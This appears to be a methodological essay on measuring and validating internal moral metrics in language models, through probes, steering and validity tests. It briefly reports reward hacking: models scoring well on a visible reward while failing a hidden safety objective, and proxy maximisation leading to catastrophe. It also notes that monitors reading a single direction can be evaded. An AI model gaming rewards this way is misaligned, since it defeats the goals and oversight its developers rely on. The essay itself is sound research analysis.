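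In a simplified example, a reward counts the agreements a model keeps, $x$, and the moral statements it makes, $y$, while the true goal counts only $x$. Keeping an agreement takes two units of effort and making a statement takes one. The model has three units, so $2x + y \le 3$.

| Stage of training | Agreements kept | Statements | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
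| Effort runs out | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| End | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Steepest ascent on the proxy raises both quantities equally until the effort runs out. From then on, the model can gain proxy reward only by replacing agreements with statements, so the true reward falls back to zero. The proxy itself does not change, but it is a good guide only until the model reaches the edge of the region.

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping training in time. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward, both treated as vectors. Training should stop when the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy vector. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so training stops at the best point.

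The theorem behind the rule guarantees that training stops before any reward within the angle starts to fall. The rule is cautious, because most of those rewards would have kept rising. In the experiments, it prevented every drop but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also needs a bound on the angle, which someone has to estimate from knowledge of the true goal. Last-layer agreement can't provide that bound, because it is calculated without using the true goal.

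Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The rewards were random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often moral fine-tuning fails. Part of the geometry does carry over to moral fine-tuning, where a rise followed by a fall needs at least two histories. With a single history and two actions, only $p$ can change, so the true reward must either rise throughout or fall throughout. With two histories, a model might first learn to cooperate where the reward and the rule agree, and then collect the remaining reward where they differ.

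Later experiments with language models show wide gaps between proxy and true rewards, though not always this rise and fall. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning with a proxy reward for surface features of its answers. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The paper calls this the signature of Goodhart's law, but the correlation between the two rewards stayed near zero, which could also mean that the proxy never tracked correctness.

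*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that, without any training on the task, leading models could score well on a visible reward but poorly on a hidden safety objective. Capable models can thus optimise a reward themselves when given a description of it. Reinforcement learning did not correct the problem.

### The case for training on the metric

This doesn't mean that laboratories should never optimise a proxy. Tennant and colleagues' penalty was a crude stand-in for a moral norm, but training on it almost eliminated the betrayals it was meant to prevent. True reward did not drop in four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. Wehner and Fritz's preference training reduced toxicity and left the probes accurate.

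In theory, proxies can also be useful, but the risk of optimising one depends on the strength of the optimisation as well as the quality of the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, under certain conditions, even a proxy with little information can improve on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

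Training on an internal metric may also improve a laboratory's models enough to outweigh the harm to the metric as a test. Suppose that 20 per cent of training runs produce a model with the right disposition, and that the metric passes 90 per cent of those models and 10 per cent of the others. A model that passes then has a 69 per cent chance of having the disposition. Now suppose that training on the metric raises the share of good models to 60 per cent, but the metric then passes all of them and half of the bad ones. The chance rises to 75 per cent, although the metric is now much worse at distinguishing good models from bad ones.

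The result depends on what training on the metric does to the models. If the share of good models had stayed at 20 per cent, a model that passed would have only a 33 per cent chance of having the disposition. The overall pass rate would be 60 per cent in this case and 80 per cent in the favourable one, but a laboratory that doesn't know how many bad models now pass can't use either figure to work out how many models are good. For that, it would need a measure that it had kept out of training.

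## What evidence would validate an internal metric?

Keeping a metric out of training protects any link it has to behaviour, but someone still has to show that the link exists. For a metric read at an earlier layer, the most obvious comparison can't show it. Once a researcher has the last-layer logits $z$ for a token, the earlier activations add nothing to a prediction of that token, $a$:

$$P(a \mid z, h_1, \dots, h_{L-1}) = P(a \mid z)$$

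The decoding rule chooses the token using only the logits, so earlier activations can affect the choice only through them. Statisticians say the logits screen off the earlier layers from the choice.

Suppose a reading at layer 12 has a correlation of 0.8 with a model's one-token choices. In a regression that also includes the last-layer gap, the reading's true coefficient is zero, so an estimate clearly different from zero would point to a coding error or a mismatch in settings. The reading can add information only about other outcomes, such as choices on other prompts, text the model writes later, or the effects of an intervention.

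An earlier-layer metric could in principle predict later text better than the last-layer gap does, though it could never do so for the next token. When the model processes a later position, attention in each layer draws on the previous layer's output at earlier positions. No layer's attention draws on the last layer's output, which affects later text only through the token the model picked. The layer 12 state at one position can therefore shape a whole paragraph by routes that bypass the last-layer gap at that position.

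### Construct, convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure traits they cannot observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl asked how to validate a test when no single behaviour defines the trait. They proposed writing down how the trait should relate to other traits and to observable behaviour, which they called a nomological network, and then testing those relations. If a prediction fails, either the measure or the theory behind the prediction is wrong, and the researcher has to find out which.

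For a disposition to keep faith with a cooperator, the network might contain these predictions:

- The reading rises more after training with a penalty for betrayal than after training with random rewards.
- Within one model, the reading is higher before it keeps an agreement than before it breaks one.
- Changing the labels of the actions leaves the reading alone, but changing whether the partner kept its word does not.
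- Pushing the activations in the direction of the reading changes how the model treats partners.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) added a way to organise such tests. Evidence is convergent when different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant when a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other traits. To test for both, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

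As an illustration, suppose a laboratory has 30 models fine-tuned with different rewards. It measures how far each model keeps faith and how readily it says yes, using both an internal reading and judgements of its written answers. The correlations with the internal reading for keeping faith might be:

| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Keeping faith, judged from text | 0.60 |
| Saying yes, judged from text | 0.15 |
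| Saying yes, internal reading | 0.30 |

The correlation of 0.60 between the first internal reading and behaviour is the convergent evidence, and it should exceed both other figures. If the two internal readings had a correlation of 0.80, they would resemble each other more than the first resembled behaviour, and both might be measuring something irrelevant, such as the overall size of the activations. Thirty models is a small sample for this purpose, since the 95 per cent interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.31 to 0.79.

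Campbell and Fiske treated agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability and agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity. The last-layer gap and the next token on the same prompt are about as similar as two methods can be.

Discriminant tests work best on cases where two explanations predict opposite results. A dataset by Shi crosses the style of a moral question (about rules or about consequences) with the verdict (permitted or prohibited). Its test set uses new phrasings and includes conflict pairs, in which the two styles predict opposite labels. For a model trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a conflict case might be an agreement that benefits the partner but harms everyone else. Deontological and utilitarian metrics should give different results in that case, although both would favour cooperation in the training game.

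### A protocol for a model trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma

The table shows one way to apply these ideas. Tennant and colleagues' combined-reward agent would be a good subject because it makes a mixture of moves, so the metric could turn out to be wrong.

| Stage | What the researcher does | Result that would count against the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Chooses the layer, token position, direction and forecasting formula, and records them with the predictions | The reading fails on prompts held back from the choice |
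| Predict | Forecasts written choices in new games with relabelled actions | The forecasts do no better than chance, or follow the labels |
| Compare | Makes the same forecasts from the last-layer gap | The earlier reading adds nothing to the gap |
| Remove | Replaces the activation's component along the direction with its average | Betrayals change no more than with matched random directions |
| Add | Pushes the activations along the direction, both ways, and has judges rate the text | The gap moves but the text does not, or a control direction does as much |

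The metric could be a linear probe that reads one of Gemma 2's 26 layers at the last token of the prompt and is trained to predict whether the model will cooperate. "Action1" should mean cooperate in half of the training prompts, so that the probe cannot succeed just by predicting which label the model will output. The researcher also has to choose the layer before seeing the new behaviour.

To test the metric's predictions, the researcher might write 200 situations, including a public goods game, a barter between farmers and a delivery agreement. In half of them, the partner has kept its word. The actions have neutral labels whose meanings vary at random, and the model answers in free text. Two judges who have not seen the metric's readings record whether the model kept its word. If swapping two labels reverses the metric's prediction but not the model's written choice, the metric is tracking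 the labels rather than the choice.

A forecast should be a probability, which the researcher can grade with the average log score,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the forecast gave to what the model actually did in situation $i$. Always forecasting 0.5 scores −0.69. Suppose the last-layer gap scores −0.62 and the gap combined with the earlier reading scores −0.58. Over 200 independent situations, the difference of 0.04 adds up to 8, so the combined forecasts made the observed behaviour $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as probable. The researcher must fit both forecasting formulas on other data, or the one with more parameters will have an unfair advantage.

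The researcher should also read the gap where it can help predict the choice. If most replies start with "I", the gap at the first token is a weak baseline. A stronger one would add a short question about the choice and read the gap after it. Another baseline is to ask the model what it would do. If the earlier reading adds nothing to these baselines, it may still be accurate, but it is unnecessary.

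To remove a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher changes each activation $h$ to

$$h' = h - (v^\top h - m)\,v$$

where $m$ is the average of $v^\top h$ over all the prompts. If the direction matters, the model's treatment of its partner should now depend less on what the partner did, and it should betray cooperators more often.

A matched control for this step moves the activation as far as removing $v$ does, but in a random direction. Suppose a typical activation has a length of 240 and its component along $v$ is typically 40 away from the average. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically about $240/\sqrt{2304}$, or 5. Removing a random direction would therefore change the activation only an eighth as much as removing $v$, and would look harmless even if $v$ had no special role. If $v$ is nothing special and is compared with 19 random moves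 of length 40, it still has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest effect. With 99 random moves, the chance is 1 in 100.

If removing the direction a metric measures doesn't change the model's behaviour, that is weaker evidence against the metric than a failed prediction, because the model may hold the same information in several directions. A metric can also predict behaviour without measuring its cause, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Such a metric might be a useful warning sign, but researchers should not describe it as the source of the model's choices, and further training could easily break the correlation.

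In the final stage, the researcher shifts the activations along $v$ at strengths set in advance and gives the resulting text to judges who do not know which condition produced it. The judges should also mark unusable answers. The controls are random directions of the same size and directions for a rival explanation, such as yes-saying. A change in the gap alone would not be enough to validate the metric, as the medical-advice experiment showed.

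### A direction carried from one game to others

No study has applied this whole protocol to a morally fine-tuned model, but several have carried out parts of it on other models. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixed a direction in one game and tested it in others. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. The model gave away an average of 49.1 per cent when the prompt called it generous and 22.1 per cent when the prompt called it selfish.

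The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that differed between the two prompts. They kept a feature only if the difference had the same sign in the original pair of prompts and in eight variations, which changed the wording or the sum of money. This left 2,048 candidates, which they sorted by the kinds of task that activated them. When they ran the generous prompt but set the 328 features most associated with multi-step reasoning to their values from the selfish prompt, donations fell by 10.3 percentage points.

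As a control, swapping the values of an equal number of candidate features drawn at random from the unsorted remainder cut donations by only 0.6 points. But roughly three quarters of the remainder had failed a test for minimum activity on other tasks, so swapping their values may have changed the activations less.

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by combining the sorted features into a steering vector and applying it, without refitting, to a prompt that assigned no personality. In the Trust Game, an investor decides how much to send to a partner, who receives three times that amount and may return some. The model invested 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent with the vector added and 2.8 per cent with it subtracted. The vector also shifted behaviour in the expected direction in a public goods game, in versions of the Dictator Game that multiplied the gift, and in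 the Ultimatum Game, where the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

This is good evidence that the direction is not specific to the Dictator Game, but a simpler explanation still has to be excluded, which is that the direction tracks larger numbers. The model always answered with a number, and in each of these games the "generous" or "fair" answer was the larger one. That is true even for the second player in the Ultimatum Game, who states the lowest offer it will accept, so that a larger number means demanding more for oneself.

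The researchers tested whether the vector shifts numbers in general by applying it to three arithmetic puzzles, where it had a negligible effect. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which may make the model's response harder to shift than its response to an open question about sharing. Asking the model how much it will keep would be a stricter test, because a more generous model should give a smaller number.

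Zhang and colleagues did not intervene on the last layer because it is directly tied to the logits. But they measured giving from the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens, so the study does not show whether the model would act generously in free text. It also tested only the effects of steering, not whether an internal reading can predict what the unsteered model will do.

An experiment closer to the training game shows why the labels need to change. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, steered Gemma-2B in a version of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma that called cooperation "green" and defection "blue". He gave the model all 64 possible histories of three rounds and recorded its probability of defecting in the fourth. He repeated this while adding and subtracting each of 2,339 features active on the prompt.

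Adding a feature that responds to the idea of sacrifice brought the average probability of defection to 22 per cent, and subtracting it brought the probability to 69 per cent. A feature for trust, which seems at least as relevant to the game, made almost no difference (47 and 50 per cent). The features for the words "green" and "blue" also had large effects. Chojnacki treats these effects as a check that the method works, but they also show that a feature with no moral content can have a large effect on cooperation.

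He also reports that subtracting a feature for "environment" made defection much more likely, and that this feature appears in both the Gemma and Llama models. Since the cooperative action was called "green", the feature may have worked through the word's association with environmentalism. Testing the same features with the colours swapped would show which of them track cooperation. He chose the striking examples from more than two thousand features, so they also need a second test on fresh prompts.

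### A layer chosen on the questionnaire that scores it

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied many more models (14, with 7 to 70 billion parameters) but chose their layers after seeing the outcome. They used moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they averaged the activations on roughly 200 short scenarios that violate it and subtracted the average for scenarios that merely break a social convention.

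As a convergent test, they projected Reddit posts onto these vectors and compared the results with human labels. The vectors separated the posts only weakly in all seven pretrained models. In the best model, a post about a given foundation scored above a post about conventions 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Yu and colleagues then steered each model along each vector while it answered a moral questionnaire. They computed ratings from the logits of the answer options and tried every layer at seven steering strengths. Among the layers where the ratings fitted a straight line well, they kept the one where ratings rose most steeply with strength. Of 70 combinations of model and foundation, 68 passed.

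That number sounds more impressive than it is. If $S$ is the questionnaire score and $\rho$ is the strength of the push, then for small pushes

$$S(\rho) \approx S(0) + S'(0)\,\rho$$

whatever the direction means. A good straight-line fit is therefore what we would expect from an irrelevant direction too, and its slope would point upwards about half the time. If the layers of a model behaved like just five independent coin flips, at least one would slope upwards 31 times out of 32, or 97 per cent of the time. The observed pass rate was also 97 per cent. To find out how much of it reflects moral content, a researcher would have to run random directions through the same search and compare both the pass rate and the size of the slopes.

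The transfer test by Yu and colleagues is less prone to this problem. They built a vector that points from authority towards care, chose the layer using the moral questionnaire, and kept the same layer for a different questionnaire about personal values. Moral psychology predicts that a push towards care should raise scores for concern about others and lower those for tradition and conformity. Scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76 per cent).

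Those 84 cases are not independent, because each model has six scores and two of them are broader scores that contain the other four. The broad score for concern about others rose in 10 of the 14 models, but 14 coin flips would give at least 10 heads about 9 per cent of the time. Eight models had all six signs right and one had none right. On a single question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved in the predicted direction.

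The discriminant evidence is mixed. Yu and colleagues conclude that the foundations are distinct directions, but loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two differed by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for sanctity and authority. If the scores follow normal distributions of equal width, they would distinguish a loyalty post from an authority post 52 per cent of the time, and a sanctity post from an authority post 72 per cent of the time. A loyalty metric in that model would therefore also measure authority. Yu and colleagues scored every questionnaire from logits, so they did not examine written answers.

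### Judging what the model writes

Li, Teng and Wang (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*. They found that 23 models failed to represent the distinction between opposed moral categories, such as care and harm, or the differences in degree within a category. Neither increasing model size nor safety training changed this.

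The two findings are compatible, because Yu and colleagues compared moral scenarios with unconventional ones, while Li and colleagues compared good acts with bad ones and used stricter measures. But the difference between them shows how much the answer to whether the model represents morality depends on the method, which is why Campbell and Fiske wanted more than one method.

Li and colleagues also evaluated generated text, which Zhang's and Yu's groups did not. In Qwen3-8B, they found features whose activity correlated above 0.1 with human ratings in a single moral domain. They adjusted those features to match the ratings more closely and added the result to the model's activations. The steered and unsteered models then answered prompts from Flames, an adversarial benchmark, and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose the better answer in each pair. The steered model won up to 75.4 per cent of the time.

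This figure is the best of 72 settings (36 layers at two strengths), but picking the best setting cannot explain much of it. If each setting had 1,000 comparisons, the best of 72 interventions with no effect would win only about 54 per cent of the time. It is less clear what the intervention changed. The judge rated answers on identifying risks and refusing illicit instructions as well as on the depth of their moral reasoning, so a more cautious model could win without having a finer moral sense.

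The most informative control would add the same features, unadjusted, at the same strength. A difference in win rates between the two versions would be evidence that the match with human ratings matters, while equal win rates would suggest that amplifying the features was enough. The experiment also does not show whether the features' original activity could predict the model's answers, because it measures the benefit of changing them.

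In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) built a discriminant test into their method by steering between two moral theories. They looked for points inside the model where pathways linked to ethical theories merge and then separate. At those points, they blocked the branch for the unwanted theory and left the earlier computation intact. They report that this alone produced more reasoning based on the desired theory, even though the prompt did not mention it.

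For finer control, Yuan and colleagues found two directions at each branch point that distinguish utilitarian from deontological reasoning. They then calculated the smallest change to the activation that makes its readings along these directions match weights the user chooses. In a simplified case where the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, changing the readings from 1 and 3 to 3 and 1 means adding 2 along the first direction and subtracting 2 along the second.

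The readings after the edit match the request because the formula solves for that match, so their agreement is guaranteed, as it is at the last layer. The evidence has to come from the model's reasoning about moral dilemmas, which the edit could have left unchanged. Yuan and colleagues report that the method reliably produced the requested balance on real-life dilemmas and largely preserved general abilities. This is the right kind of test for a metric of which theory a model applies, but it does not show whether the model would cooperate with a partner in a game, or whether the unedited readings predict its behaviour.

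### Testing the tests

Each tool in the protocol can produce a false result. For probes, the standard check is a control task with random labels, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 94 per cent on real labels and 88 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of only 6 points, so most of its accuracy could come from memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that popular grammar probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, were not selective.

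The Prisoner's Dilemma is an extreme case because a prompt with four possible histories, two meanings for the labels and two orders has only 16 versions. In 2,304 dimensions, a linear probe can learn all 65,536 ways of splitting 16 points into two classes, as long as none of the points is a weighted combination of the others. Its selectivity would then be zero. Testing it on more samples of the same prompts would not help, since identical prompts produce identical activations. The researcher has to train the probe on many wordings and test it on new wordings and games.

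We need an intervention to test whether the model uses what a probe detects, but interventions can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen with subspace patching, which copies an activation's component along one direction instead of the whole activation.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first records what the opponent did, +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second entry could drive the choice, but it is 0 on every normal prompt. The two runs are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Now take the direction halfway between the two entries, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and copy the component along it from the cooperative run into the other:

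$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second entry has changed from 0 to 1, so the choice changes too. The patch has turned an unused record of the opponent's move into a signal that never normally occurs, which makes it look as if the model normally uses that record to choose. A researcher can detect this illusion by patching each entry alone, since neither patch would change the choice.

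A search for the direction with the largest effect makes the problem more likely. For a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the first entry, the patch changes the second entry by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta = \sin 2\theta$, which is greatest at 45 degrees, so the search would select the misleading direction. The average difference between the two runs points along the first entry, and patching along it correctly has no effect. For a direction found by searching, a fairer control is to repeat the search with shuffled labels and compare the best result from each search, because random directions are not a sufficient control.

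Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the wider conclusion in a 2024 reply. They argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion can include even intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the cases found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had presented an example where they thought the method worked, and did not reject it altogether. The example with two entries holds regardless of how common the problem is in real models.

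Later results suggest that a single direction is a fragile basis for a metric. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that random directions could move a reading of cooperation almost as far as the intended direction. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* warns that a defence tied to one moral direction will miss attacks that use other directions in the same subspace, because the directions for different moral systems can partly substitute for one another. A monitor that reads one direction could miss them too. The protocol's removal stage should therefore remove a small group of directions and compare the result with removing random groups that match it in number and in effect on the activations.

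A laboratory can also test the whole protocol on models whose training it controls. It could train one group of models to avoid betraying cooperators, with labels, wording and games that change throughout, and another group only to write "action1". In the original game, both groups would cooperate with cooperators and show perfect agreement at the last layer. If the metric passes the tests on the second group, the tests have failed to detect that those models learned only to write a label. If it fails them on the first group, either the metric is poor or the tests are too strict, and checking whether those models avoid betraying cooperators in new games would help to decide which.
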